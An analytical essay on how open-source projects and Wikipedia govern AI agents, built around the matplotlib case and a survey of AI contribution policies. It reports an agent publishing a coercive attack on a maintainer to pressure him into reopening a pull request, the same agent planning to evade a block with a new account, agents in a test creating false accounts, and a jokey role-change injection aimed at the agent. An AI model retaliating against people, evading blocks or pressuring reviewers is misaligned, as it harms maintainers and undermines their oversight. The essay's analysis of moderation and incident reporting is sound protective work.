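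Projects are stricter about AI in comments and discussions, which 13.9% of the policies permit and 27.8% forbid. This makes sense if maintainers are protecting their attention, because when a contributor answers their questions by pasting them into a chatbot, the maintainers are talking to a machine without knowing it.

An operator may not realise that a boundary applies to them. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records this problem on a chat network that many open-source projects use. Bots may not join a channel there without permission from the people who run it, but agents kept turning up anyway. Emails from several of their operators suggested that they thought the policy didn't apply to their software. Someone had already proposed a clearer entry in the network's FAQ.

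In another policy, Libera.Chat tells people to assume that a language model may do anything its software allows. This is a good basis for a boundary because it doesn't depend on the operator's good intentions. A bot that can post in any channel needs permission for all of them, even if its operator has told it to stay in one.

Wikipedia has long set boundaries on which bots may edit and what they may do. A bot's operator files a public request describing the task, and experienced volunteers on the Bot Approvals Group examine it, usually after a trial with a limited number of edits. Approval covers only that task, and the operator remains responsible for the bot's edits. Editors therefore have a named account to watch, a task description to check its edits against, and someone to contact when the bot goes wrong.

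Wikipedia editors disagreed about whether these arrangements applied to AI agents. The Wikipedian reports that, in a discussion that began in mid-February, some editors argued that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" covered agents whatever technology they used. Others replied that older bots had caused concern mainly because of their speed and volume, while an agent can edit at a human pace. TomWikiAssist had edited at that pace, but its block as an unapproved bot remained in place.

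On 20 March, Wikipedia's volunteer editors accepted a rule that prohibits using language models to "generate or rewrite article content", with some exceptions, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Wikipedia already had a narrower rule against generating new articles from scratch, but reports about AI text were overwhelming editors. The new rule concerns how somebody produced the text, so editors don't have to decide whether an account belongs to an agent or to a person copying from a chatbot. Wikipedia still needs bot approval, because an agent can do plenty of damage without writing any text, for example by moving hundreds of articles into the wrong category.

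### Monitoring

The monitors Ostrom describes need to be able to see what people do without too much effort. Cox and colleagues describe an irrigation system in Peru where farmers water one section at a time before moving to the next. Everyone is already watching the section being watered, so taking extra water is hard to hide.

Open-source projects also work in public, but someone has to read a change to tell whether it is sound. Monitoring therefore uses up the attention that the rules are supposed to protect, whereas a forest guard doesn't use up wood by patrolling. A project that thoroughly checks every submission for signs of an agent may spend most of the attention it was trying to save.

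Checks that take little effort are better, even if they catch less. The maintainers of Vitest, a tool for testing software, label a pull request "maybe automated" if it seems to involve no human. They close it after three days unless a real person responds. A human contributor can answer in a minute, and until then nobody has to review the code. Agents can answer too, so the check will weaken as they get better at sounding like people.

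Before its dispute with MJ Rathbun, Matplotlib was working on a simple check for AI use. Ecosyste.ms' list, *GitHub / matplotlib/matplotlib issues and pull requests*, includes an earlier proposal to have the bot that greets new contributors ask whether they used AI. The question takes no reviewer time and reminds honest people of the rule. It is less effective with unattended agents, which often leave out disclosures even when the rules require them.

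Contributors who want to disclose their use of AI must also work out how. Most policies that specify where to disclose it name the pull request description or the commit message, the short note attached to a saved change. RustPython asks for a line beginning "Assisted-by" and prohibits "Co-authored-by", which many coding agents add automatically, while Apache Kafka accepts "Co-Authored-By". Both projects may have good reasons for their rules, and Ostrom's second principle favours rules that suit local conditions. But an operator may send an agent to fifty projects in a day, whereas the farmers Ostrom studied had to learn the rules of only one irrigation system. Projects would give up very little independence by adopting a shared format for disclosure.

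Wikipedia has instead reduced the work each case takes. Volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 and maintain a guide to the signs of machine-written text. Editors can also delete obviously AI-generated drafts without the usual waiting period. The volunteers who monitor for AI text are members of the community, and this condition most clearly separated success from failure in Cox and colleagues' cases. The guide helps them catch careless agents, but an agent that avoids the listed signs would still get past the volunteers.

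### Graduated sanctions at matplotlib

Graduated sanctions suit people who have made a mistake, will remember a warning and want to stay in the group. A light first penalty shows them that somebody noticed and leaves the relationship intact. Cox and colleagues describe these sanctions as a way to keep a community together while still punishing severe cases.

Matplotlib's *Community management guide* follows this pattern. A moderator first warns the user, explaining what they did wrong and how to fix it. This warning can be private. If the behaviour continues, the moderator gives a public warning, which should mention the consequence of ignoring it. The next step is a temporary ban, lasting one week by default and longer for later offences, and the last is a permanent ban. Moderators should give their reasons publicly where possible, tell the other maintainers about bans, and keep a record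 of the behaviour when feasible.

But moderators may ban a user immediately in some circumstances, including "when the user is an agent or bot". This exception lets moderators skip the stages, but the separate instruction to give reasons publicly has no exception for agents, so a moderator who bans one without a warning should still explain why.

The page's history doesn't establish that Matplotlib added this clause because of MJ Rathbun. The *Community management guide* for version 3.10.1, from early 2025, has no moderation section. The section appears in the guide for version 3.11.0, which Matplotlib (2026) released on 11 June 2026. The attack happened between those dates, but several projects had already asked for clearer moderation guidelines in March 2025, according to Matplotlib's meeting notes, and NumFOCUS, the non-profit that supports many of them, was working on some. The incident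 may have prompted the clause about agents, or the maintainers may have included it in a section they were writing anyway.

Communities have a good case for skipping the stages and banning an agent at the start. A warning doesn't affect later sessions unless the agent saves it. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, try to ensure this. Their contribution guide instructs unsupervised agents to stop and to update their memory or configuration so that they no longer target llama.cpp. A temporary ban is even less useful, since a week's wait is no burden to an agent and its operator may not notice. A moderator also has to write each warning, check whether it worked and come back for the next stage. If this takes 10 minutes at each of four steps, forty agents take almost 27 hours, compared with under 7 hours if the moderator bans each one immediately.

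The first argument against banning suspected agents without warning is that moderators may mistake people for agents. When agents are a small minority, even moderators with a fairly accurate test can ban more people than agents. In an invented example, 50 of the 1,000 accounts that contribute to a project are unsupervised agents, and moderators recognise 90% of them but also mistake 5% of the humans for agents. They would ban 45 agents and about 48 people. The people most at risk are those who use AI with permission, and perhaps those who write in a second language and have a chatbot correct their English. A warning would give them a chance to reply before losing access.

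Like public shaming, immediate bans also reward concealment. An agent that admits it is an AI can lose its account at once, while one that pretends to be human gets two warnings and a one-week suspension. This discourages the disclosure that nearly half of the surveyed policies require.

A moderator can meet most of these objections by separating the agent's access from the operator's standing. Blocking the account immediately stops the agent from taking up more attention, and the block can be reversible. Graduated sanctions then apply to the operator, who can get the account back by explaining what happened and changing the agent's instructions, and who faces a longer exclusion for a repeat offence. Matplotlib's instruction to keep records is important here because the project's records may be the only reliable account of the first offence. If nobody comes forward, the block stays in place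 and the project has spent ten minutes on it.

### What other projects threaten to do

Few of the measures in other projects' policies seem designed to reform anyone. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against "AI slop", low-quality material produced in bulk with AI. The percentages are shares of those countermeasures, not of the 281 policies.

| Countermeasure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
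| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 | 48.4% |
| Ban or block the user | 39 | 20.8% |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% |
| Restrict new or external contributors | 9 | 4.8% |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | 3.2% |
| Add instructions for agents | 4 | 2.1% |
| Label the pull request | 4 | 2.1% |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
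| Denounce the user publicly | 3 | 1.6% |

Closing a pull request is by far the most common response, and it has several advantages as a commons rule. It works the same way whether the author is a person, a supervised agent or something nobody can identify, and it takes very little attention. It also serves as a mild first sanction, because someone who made an honest mistake can improve the work and try again. But some policies allow closing without comment, which gives that person no guidance on what to improve.

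Public denunciation is rare, but it goes much further. Ghostty, a terminal program, keeps a public list of people who have submitted obviously poor AI-generated work. It blocks all future contributions from anyone on the list and, in its policy, invites other projects to use the list too. Sharing the list means that projects don't each have to discover the same offender. But it also turns one maintainer's judgement into a penalty across many communities, which is far from a graduated sanction. The penalty is heaviest for human contributors with a long history under one name, who probably don't cause most of the trouble.

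The survey covers projects' written policies, and doesn't measure how often projects carry out these threats or whether the threats work. The projects it covers are popular, with a median of 328 contributors. A project with one maintainer may close its pull requests to strangers without writing a policy.

### Appeals and complaints

Ostrom's sixth principle calls for quick and easy ways to settle disputes. It relies on complaining still taking some effort, so that people mostly bring disputes they care about. Agents remove this limit. After losing its account, TomWikiAssist wrote a complaint citing three Wikipedia policies, and an agent could do the same after every refusal. Somebody has to read each complaint, so an appeals process that is free to use becomes another shared resource that agents can exhaust.

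Operators still need a way to appeal, and so do people whom moderators have mistaken for agents. Matplotlib directs anyone who wants to challenge a ban to its code of conduct process. In March 2025 its maintainers were discussing whether a NumFOCUS working group should investigate reports and make binding decisions, or only make recommendations. They thought an outside body would remove conflicts of interest and save them from having to become experts, but worried that it might not share the project's values. By May they had applied to join and leaned towards binding decisions.

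The dispute with MJ Rathbun shows why independence matters. Shambaugh closed the pull request and then became the target of the attack, so he would have been a poor choice to judge any appeal by the operator against a ban, however fair he tried to be. A body serving several projects is also an example of Ostrom's nested governance, and it could notice if the same operator had caused trouble in three of them.

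A community can keep appeals easy for people without opening them to agents if it accepts them only from a human who takes responsibility for the account. That person could identify themselves privately. An agent whose operator has lost interest would then have no appeal, but reinstating it would achieve little because nobody would supervise it.

### Who gets to change the rules?

Commons tend to do better when the people affected by a rule can help change it, partly because they know things outsiders don't. A fisher, for example, knows where the young fish gather. An agent might also usefully report a contradiction between two pages of a contribution guide, and a maintainer can fix it whoever points it out.

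Giving agents a say in the decision is different, because one operator can create as many agents as they like. More than 36 participants had joined Wikipedia's discussion of agents by the time The Wikipedian described it. If an operator had added ten agents to 36 people, the agents would have made up over a fifth of the participants, and none of them would have had to clean up articles afterwards. In his reply on the pull request, Shambaugh wrote that unsolicited advocacy from agents about matplotlib's AI policy did not contribute productively to the debate, though he expected the policy to adapt as AI became more capable and reliable.

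Operators have a stronger claim, because the rules affect them and they can give reasons, hear objections and accept a compromise. Bryan Jacobs, who thought Wikipedia was wrong about AI, could have argued for a trial under his own account, which would have taken much less of other editors' time than an agent's undeclared articles did. Contributors who use AI under supervision have an even stronger claim, since many of them are already members and some are maintainers.

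The rules are open to change. Hora and colleagues followed 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 of them created in 2026, and found that maintainers had already revised 51%. Only 31 of the 196 saved changes came with a clear explanation. Eight of these concerned quality controls, seven disclosure, five human accountability, and five making the policy easier to find. Three restricted the use of AI, and three extended the policy to new activities, such as AI-written reviews. Two of the restrictions kept AI away from easy tasks that come with instructions, much as matplotlib reserves some tasks for beginners. NetBox, a tool for managing computer networks, instead dropped its ban on AI-generated pull requests and wrote guidance for agents.

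Ostrom would have expected rules to change as users learned what worked. The survey doesn't show whether maintainers consulted anyone before making these revisions, so it is better evidence that they experimented than that others took part. Frequent changes also make the rules harder for visitors to follow, because an operator who carefully configured an agent in March may be breaking them by June.

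### Quotas and vouching for newcomers

Fishing communities often limit each boat's catch, and a few software projects have begun to limit demands on reviewers' attention in a similar way. Kilo Code, which makes a coding agent, asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at a time, especially if they are new. Such a limit wouldn't affect most people submitting a first bug fix. An operator could get around it by using several accounts, so it works best when new accounts are hard to obtain or when the project also limits the total number of open pull requests from newcomers.

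Vouching makes a new account much less useful to an offender. A stranger can't submit work until an existing member vouches for them, and the project can withdraw that permission if they abuse it. The member who vouched might also lose the right to vouch for others, which gives members a reason to check whom they let in. In the reputation model from the first section, this raises *κ*, the cost of getting re-established after misconduct, because an offender has to find another member willing to take the risk.

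An AI agent's operator can evade Ghostty's list of excluded people by opening another account. A new account doesn't help if a community admits only people whom its members have vouched for. But vouching makes every newcomer find a sponsor because some operators misbehave, whereas an exclusion list leaves almost all newcomers alone. Vouching is most likely to turn away people who don't already know anyone in the community, such as a student in another country who has found a bug and is willing to fix it.

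The number of such people that projects lose isn't known. Hora and colleagues found nine policies that restrict new or external contributors and three that stop accepting pull requests entirely. PocketBase, for example, temporarily let only existing collaborators open pull requests because of AI spam, and asked everyone else to open an issue or a discussion with a link to their code. Hora and colleagues say it is unclear whether such measures are sustainable, and call for research on how they affect legitimate contributors.

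A project could collect some of this evidence itself by introducing vouching for one part of its code and leaving another open. It would count the first-time contributors to each part, how many of them were still contributing a year later, and the hours that reviewers spent. The year matters because a scheme that halves reviewers' work may look like a success for months. But some of the people it turned away would have become reviewers, and without them the project will eventually have less reviewer attention to share.

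Until somebody runs such a test, milder boundaries seem safer. A newcomer could submit one small change without a sponsor and need one only before sending more. Some scholars whom Cox and colleagues cite argue that access to a commons often weakens gradually instead of stopping at a fixed line. Open-source projects already work this way, since anyone can read the code but only a few people can merge changes. The first small change would still take a reviewer some time, but it would let a person with no contacts show a member what they can do.

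## How should a public response be written?

Replying to an agent takes up maintainers' limited attention, just as reviewing its code does, so they have good reason to leave out anything that doesn't help a reader. Shambaugh's reply to MJ Rathbun, posted after the agent had published its attack, had about 620 words in seven paragraphs. His earlier comment closing the pull request had 23 words. He wrote the long reply mostly for future agents and his blog post "for the rest of us", but much of the reply is more useful to people than to agents.

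### Shambaugh's reply, part by part

Shambaugh began by observing that people and agents were still developing norms for dealing with each other. "I will extend you grace and I hope you do the same," he wrote. A calm opening might lead the agent to answer calmly. It probably helped bystanders more, who could compare it with the agent's talk of prejudice and insecurity. But it also made the norm against attacks like the agent's sound less settled than it was. Three paragraphs later, Shambaugh wrote that such an attack would be inappropriate in any context, with or without a written policy.

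His explanation of the policy could help other maintainers, newcomers and any agent that opens the thread later. He referred readers to the explanation his colleague Tim Hoffmann had already given, then added that the project considers review burden, trust and community health as well as speed. But he mostly explained why the project reserves easy issues for beginners. He mentioned the broader rule, that a human must vouch for any new code, only in passing, two paragraphs from the end. An agent or operator who read just the first part could reasonably conclude that harder issues were open to agents.

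He told the operator that "responsibility for an agent's conduct in this community rests on whoever deployed it". He had just said that a human might have directed the post, the agent might have produced it alone, or it might have been something in between. His statement about responsibility applied in every case, so he didn't have to guess. It didn't include a request, but in his blog post he asked the operator to get in touch, promised that he wasn't upset and accepted anonymous contact. He also suggested that anyone unsure whether the agent was theirs should check. The operator later came forward anonymously, although nobody can tell whether the invitation was the reason.

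Shambaugh named the violation precisely: publishing a blog post that accused a maintainer of prejudice for closing a pull request. Bystanders could therefore see that he objected to the attack, not the code. He also didn't repeat the agent's claims about his character, which would have spread them further. However, he named the violation almost 180 words into the reply, where people who skim may miss it.

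He then wrote that such attacks would normally "warrant an immediate ban", but that he would hold off to see how this "first-of-its-kind situation" developed. Holding off had some value for research, because the agent stayed in the thread and apologised. It sent a weaker message to other operators, who learned of the penalty and saw the project waive it in the same paragraph. Human contributors might also wonder why an agent got more leniency than they would. The novelty of the situation was a fair reason to waive the ban in February, but it can't justify waiving the next one.

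The reply also described an acceptable way to object, which was to leave a comment asking for an explanation. This is probably the most useful part for an agent, because asking a question is an added step, and the agents in RepoComplianceBench were much better at adding a step than at stopping. This part of the reply also showed sympathetic bystanders that the project had a way to hear complaints. But an agent can keep asking questions indefinitely, so a project that copies this part should set a limit, such as one comment.

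Shambaugh then asked agents not to comment on matplotlib's AI policy. That could save maintainers from reading a lot of machine-written advocacy, but it seems to conflict with the invitation to ask about policies. He presumably meant that an agent may ask why the project made a decision but shouldn't campaign to change the rules, and it would have been clearer to write that. He also warned that the project would treat such advocacy "accordingly". The warning would have been more useful if it had told operators what would happen, for example "We will delete these comments".

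The last two paragraphs are the most clearly meant for future agents and the least likely to help anyone else. In one, he advised agents to read a project's contribution guide before starting work, or the issue's comments and the README file if there is no guide. This is good advice, but an agent that finds it in a closed pull request is already researching the project and so has less need of it. In the other, he argued that matplotlib needs human judgement because its charts are made for people to look at, which may be true but gives a hostile reader one more claim to dispute.

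### Four ways to answer the same attack

Suppose an agent attacks a maintainer in public after its pull request is rejected. The table rates how much good four responses are likely to do with each audience. Ratings marked E rest at least partly on a study or a documented case, and those marked J rest on judgement.

| Response | Agent | Operator | Bystanders | Future models | Volunteer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
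| Silence and a quiet block | Medium (E) | Low (J) | Low (J) | None (J) | Minutes (J) |
| One-line ban with a reason | Medium (E) | Medium (J) | Medium (J) | Low (E) | Minutes (J) |
| Mockery | Low (J) | Low (J) | Harmful (E) | Low, perhaps harmful (J) | Minutes, then moderation (E) |
| Full explanation, no ban | Low to medium (E) | Medium (J) | High (E) | Low (E) | An hour or more (J) |

A block stops an account, as Wikipedia's block of TomWikiAssist did, whether or not anyone explains it. But an agent given no reason has only an obstacle to get around. On its blog, the agent MJ Rathbun listed a blocked pull request at PySCF, a chemistry package, as an obstacle and suggested reopening it from a different account. A reason might not have changed that plan, but the agent's operator, who followed its work through the blog, might have seen the reason there.

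Shambaugh's 23-word closing comment was close to the one-line response, although he closed the pull request without banning anyone. He cited the agent's website as evidence that it was an agent, and an earlier discussion as evidence that the issue was for humans. The attack followed within hours, so giving a short, civil reason doesn't prevent retaliation. But it leaves a record that other people can check, and research on removed posts generally supports giving offenders a reason.

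Commenters began mocking the agent in the same thread. Several tried to hijack it with joke instructions, according to Edwards and Orland's *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*, which Ars Technica later withdrew over its invented quotations. One commenter told the agent that it was now a 22-year-old motorcycle enthusiast from South Korea. A maintainer soon locked the thread, which stopped serious comments along with the jokes. The "harmful" rating for bystanders comes from the Twitch study, in which users copied moderators more than anyone else. That study was about spam, so it is indirect evidence, and it applies more to a maintainer who mocks an agent than to a stranger who does.

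The high rating for a full explanation is also based on thin evidence, mainly Shambaugh's impression that the agent had less support among people who had read his side. The agent apologised after his reply, but the reply may not have been the reason.

A long explanation can also prompt a long reply. The Linux kernel maintainer krzk complains about contributors who answer review comments with machine-written text that is "overly long, overly polite". He minds Sashiko, an AI reviewer, much less because it identifies itself as an AI and he can choose to skip it. When the text comes from a person's email address, he has to read some of it before he knows whether he is wasting his time.

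A project can get most of the benefit of both approaches by writing the full explanation once and linking to it from a one-line ban. Suppose a full reply takes 90 minutes and a one-line reply with a link takes two. Full replies to forty agents would take 60 hours, while one explanation and forty short replies would take less than three. Silence still makes sense for accounts that post only to get a reply, or when there are so many accounts that even two minutes each is too much.

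### The dispute over courtesy

Edwards and Orland wrote that Shambaugh had responded "as if the agent were a person with a legitimate grievance". Many critics called this a mistake, though Edwards and Orland did not. Sean Scherer, a reader who commented on Shambaugh's post, asked him to stop using phrases about agents getting angry or understanding norms, since programs can only imitate emotion in their text. Another reader asked how anyone would test for understanding if following an unfamiliar instruction correctly doesn't count.

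A maintainer doesn't need to settle that question. A speed-limit sign works on a self-driving car that can read it, whatever is going on inside the car, and instructions to an agent can work the same way. The better objection is that if a maintainer reasons with the agent as though it were the other party to a quarrel, people may forget that somebody chose to run it and is responsible for it. Shambaugh guarded against this with his sentence about whoever deployed the agent, but he addressed most of the reply to "you".

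People argued more sharply about standing in a Hacker News discussion that began with a comment by japhyr. The commenter brhaeh disliked the "politeness and hedging" and thought that promising to adapt the policy as AI improved "just legitimizes AI". Another, PKop, argued that friendly prose makes spammers think there is something to negotiate. But japhyr thought Shambaugh was writing to everyone watching the thread. The most persistent defender, staticassertion, added that an insult pleases people who already agree and persuades nobody else.

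LexiMax, on the critics' side, replied that the maintainers didn't need to work hard to persuade the crowd because it already agreed with them. That was mostly true, but an explanation might have persuaded the minority who sided with the agent. LexiMax also suggested that a reply can dismiss the agent and still persuade onlookers, and staticassertion accepted that this might be reasonable. By then they were mainly disagreeing about length and tone.

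Critics also worry that replies reward people who want attention. Provoking replies is a real tactic. In December 2024, Willison described a ring of bots on the social network Bluesky that politely disagreed with people's posts to goad them into arguing, though it was unclear what their owners gained. The commenter adharmad pointed out that an agent can keep up any kind of conversation indefinitely, whether patient or abusive, while a person can't. The matplotlib affair did attract attention, and Longterm Wiki lists two Hacker News discussions of it, with about 911 and 2,105 points. But the agent published its attack after a curt closing comment, before anyone had been courteous to it, so courtesy can't have provoked the attack, though it may have kept the argument going.

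Some critics wanted the response to hurt. One wrote that AI users "should fear verbal abuse and shame", and others pointed out that the agent had just used abuse and shame to try to get its code merged. Insults are also risky because moderators will sometimes mistake an ordinary contributor for an agent. A courteous refusal does that person little harm, but an insult might drive them away.

Courtesy towards agents is easier to justify by its effect on the people reading than by its effect on future models, which its defenders also cite. One project's replies are unlikely to change a future model, and the training studies didn't test the effect of a maintainer's manners.

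A maintainer can be courteous and still decline to hold a conversation with the agent. Seth Larson, an open-source developer, responded to the attack without addressing the agent. In *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* (2026), he took three short paragraphs to describe what the agent had done, call its behaviour unacceptable and its deployment "deeply irresponsible", and ask AI platforms for better safeguards. He used no insults and clearly was not inviting negotiation.

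Writing in the third person also makes the rule apply to other agents. "AI agents may not submit code here" covers an agent that opens the page a year later, while "You may not submit code here" applies to only one account. Shambaugh could have closed the pull request by writing that, according to the account's website, it came from an OpenClaw agent. That would have kept the evidence and the reason without starting a dialogue. On balance, the defenders are right about tone and the critics are right about conversation, so a maintainer should be polite, write about the agent instead of to it, and not reply again.

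### Why a refusal should mention pressure

MJ Rathbun wrote in its work log that a next step was to watch whether Shambaugh backed down. An attack like this is coercive because it harms someone in a way they might escape by giving in. In his reply, Shambaugh condemned the attack and defended the decision to close the pull request, but he never said outright that the blog post wouldn't get it reopened.

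In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why that sentence matters. He argued that people can strengthen their position by visibly giving up the freedom to concede. A threat is worth making only if its target can still give in. If the person making it knows the target can't, carrying it out takes effort and gains nothing.

A public statement alone doesn't bind anyone, so a project should back it with a procedure. For example, it could let only maintainers who weren't attacked reopen a disputed pull request. Pressuring the person who closed it would then be pointless, because that person couldn't reopen it.

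It is harder to see why anyone would believe a refusal that leaves the refuser worse off than giving in would. The game theorist Reinhard Selten examined this problem in "The Chain Store Paradox" (1978). A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and a local rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 and the rival earns 1. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing.

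The chain would earn 85 if it fought the first three rivals and the other 17 stayed away, compared with 40 if it shared in every town. But in the last town it has no later rivals to deter, so it would rather share and earn 2 than fight and earn nothing, and the last rival can safely enter. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore can't deter the twentieth rival, so the chain should share there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so no rival should ever believe the threat. Selten thought the logic was sound but still found fighting early more convincing as practical advice, which is why he called it a paradox.

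Later game theorists showed that a small doubt can make the threat credible again. If rivals think the chain might be the kind that always fights, even a chain that isn't gains by fighting until it is near the last town. Maintainers are in a better position than Selten's chain store because they don't know which agent will be the last, so the reasoning has no final case to start from. Refusing may not leave them any worse off either. Matplotlib's maintainers decided that they wouldn't have merged the change from anyone, so if they had said that pressure wouldn't work, that would have been true.

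*Blackmail fail*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes a small human precedent. In September 2012, somebody registered accounts under Gwern's name on a forum and demanded $32 in Bitcoin for them. The extortionist said the price would halve every six months and threatened to start posting under Gwern's name after a year. Gwern published a signed refusal and copied it to the forum's owner and a mailing list. He reasoned that someone could do this on countless sites, so paying once would expose him to unlimited further demands.

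In the refusal, Gwern attributed this conclusion to backward induction, which means reasoning from the last round to the first. He later suspected that the argument wasn't quite right, and Selten's game shows why. Backward induction needs a last round, and when there is one it tends to favour giving in. Gwern also made a better argument, which was Schelling's, when he compared his position to refusing to negotiate with hostage-takers.

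The extortionist never replied, though Gwern had thought a reply more likely than not. Gwern paid nothing and came to no harm. But the extortionist may have lost interest without ever seeing the refusal, and the refusal didn't stop others from threatening him. In December 2013, somebody who believed Gwern had invented Bitcoin tried to blackmail him for billions of dollars, and a few months later an online drug market threatened to expose his identity. They may not have heard of the earlier refusal.

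Refusals aimed at AI agents could easily fail for the same reason. Suppose merging an unwanted change takes a maintainer *m* = 3 hours of later upkeep, while holding out against an attack takes *h* = 8 hours. Another *N* = 10 operators have agents that would try the same thing unless they learn that it doesn't work, and a share *q* of them learn of the refusal. Always refusing takes less time than always giving in if

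*h* + (1 − *q*)*Nh* < (1 + *N*)*m*.

With these invented numbers, giving in takes 33 hours altogether, and refusing takes less only if at least 69% of the operators or their agents learn of the refusal. If half do, refusing takes 48 hours, and if none do, it takes 88. Few will find a single comment in a closed thread, because agents rarely open even a project's policy file. So a project should also put the statement in its contribution guide and in the instruction file that agent software loads automatically.

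Quicker refusals are a more reliable solution. If the maintainer blocks each account in ten minutes and doesn't argue, eleven refusals take less than two hours, even if nobody hears about any of them. The calculation also leaves out the harm of adding code to widely used software because somebody was bullied. That harm is a reason to refuse however many hours it takes.

The commitment should be only that the project won't change a decision because of pressure. Maintainers make mistakes, and a project that promised never to reconsider would end up defending some bad decisions. A project can ignore the number and tone of complaints and still correct an error that a responsible person points out.

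### A model response

In this invented case, an account called harbor-finch submits code to Tidewater, a library for forecasting tides. Its profile describes it as an autonomous agent. A maintainer closes the pull request because no human has reviewed the code. The agent then publishes a post calling the maintainer corrupt and promises a new post every day until the project reopens the pull request. A second maintainer posts the reply below and locks the thread.

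| Sentence in the reply | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| "Tidewater accepts code only from a person who has reviewed it and can answer questions about it, whether or not they used AI." | The rule comes first, for people who skim. The wording also covers a human who pastes in unchecked code from a chatbot. |
| "This pull request did not meet that rule, so we closed it." | Other maintainers can see which rule the decision rests on and apply it in the same way. |
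| "The account harbor-finch then published a personal attack on the maintainer who closed it, which breaks our code of conduct." | It names the act without repeating the accusation or guessing at a motive. It remains accurate if a human wrote the post. |
| "We have blocked the account." | Bystanders and other operators can see that the project enforces the rule. |
| "Two other maintainers have reviewed the decision, and further posts will not change it." | The agent was counting on the maintainer giving in. Sharing the decision makes the refusal easier to believe and takes pressure off one person. |
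| "Whoever runs the account is responsible for it and can appeal privately through our conduct address." | The operator gets something to do and a reason to come forward without facing a crowd. A person blocked by mistake can use the same route. |
| "AI agents reading this should not submit code or comments here, and should show this message to their operators." | It covers agents that open the page later. Reporting to the operator is a step an agent can take without disobeying anyone. |
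| "The contribution guide explains our reasons." | Readers who want the full argument can find it, and the maintainers don't have to write it again. |

The second maintainer doesn't say how the project recognises agents that don't identify themselves, since explaining this would help the next operator hide one. The maintainer also doesn't offer grace, because the operator can get a fair hearing through the private appeal without any suggestion that the rule against personal attacks is still open to discussion. If the agent had only submitted the code and not attacked anyone, the first two and last two sentences of the response would be enough.

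## What do public responses add to the oversight of AI agents?

Tidewater's reply settles the matter only on Tidewater's pages. Harbor-finch is still running and could open an account with another project the same afternoon. Overseeing an agent requires noticing what it does, finding out why, and being able to correct or stop it. Volunteer communities are well placed to notice, but they depend on others for nearly everything else.

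### Signals and controls

Blocking an agent's account is a control, because it changes what the agent can do whether or not the agent or its operator cooperates. But a block works only on the community's own site, and the community can't see the agent's instructions, correct the model or shut the agent down. Stating the norm, describing the violation and appealing to the operator are signals, which give people information they may or may not act on.

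| Who | What they can do | What they need from the community |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Change the instructions, withdraw tools, stop the agent | A link to what happened and a private way to reply |
| Platform, such as GitHub | Suspend the account everywhere on the site, preserve or remove its posts, look for linked accounts | Account names, links and times |
| Developer | Search its logs, cut off a customer, change the model or its safeguards | The agent's exact words, times, and the model's name if anyone knows it |
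| Regulator | Make companies report incidents and keep records, look for patterns | A dated, factual account that shows why the case falls under the law |

These parties' controls have gaps too. Shambaugh says no central actor can shut down OpenClaw agents, because they run on both commercial and open models, using free software that people have copied to hundreds of thousands of personal computers. A developer can refuse to serve an operator, but it can't take back a model the operator has downloaded. Platforms have a similar problem with accounts. According to SC Media, GitHub suspended an agent's account over malicious repositories during AISI's July test, and the agent appealed. Agents in the test also used anonymity services to create false accounts.

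The test also shows that an operator can do much more than a community to stop an agent. Demir's public warning helped protect one project but didn't stop the agent. Once AISI noticed the activity, it ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Demir couldn't have told AISI sooner, because nothing about the accounts indicated who ran them or even that they belonged to an AI.

### The public record as evidence

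Shambaugh wanted GitHub to keep MJ Rathbun's account online as evidence. Without it, anyone studying the case later would have had to rely on copies and the memories of the people involved.

Such evidence can change quickly. The agent that Demir challenged altered its code, for example, but Reuters (2026) could still confirm his account from archived GitHub messages and emails written at the time. A maintainer who suspects an agent should therefore save a copy of the page before replying.

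Communities also have good reasons to remove what an agent leaves behind. Agents in AISI's test reused what earlier agents had posted, and AISI worked with GitHub to remove such material. Investigators need a copy, but they can keep it where other agents won't find it.

Incident databases preserve cases in a more organised form. The AI Incident Database gave the matplotlib case a number and a date, and linked it to the separate incident of the invented quotations in Ars Technica. It also keeps a copy of Shambaugh's first post. Its page on open-source maintainers lists the matplotlib and AISI cases together, which may help somebody notice that agents are putting pressure on maintainers in both.

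A database entry is no more reliable than its sources. The entry for the matplotlib case lists six reports, but they are not six independent confirmations, because four are Shambaugh's own posts and a fifth is the article that Ars Technica retracted. The entry also names matplotlib itself, a software library, among the AI systems allegedly implicated.

Public responses help determine which cases reach these collections. The *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), run by the AI security company Enkrypt AI, requires a source that its staff can fetch and quote. When an agent breaks a small project's rules, the project's own thread may be the only such source. Even a public thread may not be enough. For METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), an AI agent searched public documents and found 24 incidents with enough detail to include. Twenty-one came from Anthropic's reports on its new models,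 three came from an OpenAI blog post, and none came from a community's own account.

### What a useful report contains

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation and other industries use to investigate accidents. It looks for causes in how people built and configured the agent, in the situation the agent faced, and in observable errors such as overlooking or misreading information. In the matplotlib case, the persona file was part of the configuration and the closed pull request was part of the situation. The agent also seems to have misunderstood a contribution rule as personal prejudice. An investigator would need different information to test each explanation, and the public had only some of it.

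| Information | What became public about MJ Rathbun | Who could supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Times of its activity on GitHub | The operator and the model providers |
| The agent's own text | Its posts, comments and work log | The providers, for drafts and reasoning |
| Model and version | Several models from several providers | The operator |
| Instructions | A persona file, shared six days later | The operator, for other files and messages |
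| Tools | GitHub's command-line program and a blog | The operator |
| Response and result | The refusal, Shambaugh's reply, the apology and the agent's later activity | Nobody, since the community had this already |

A community can fill in the second and last rows better than anyone else. It should copy the agent's words exactly, because a summary can't be matched against a log. It should also record what happened after each response and separate what people saw from what they suspect. For example, "The account posted this at 14:05" will still be true if the account turns out to belong to a person.

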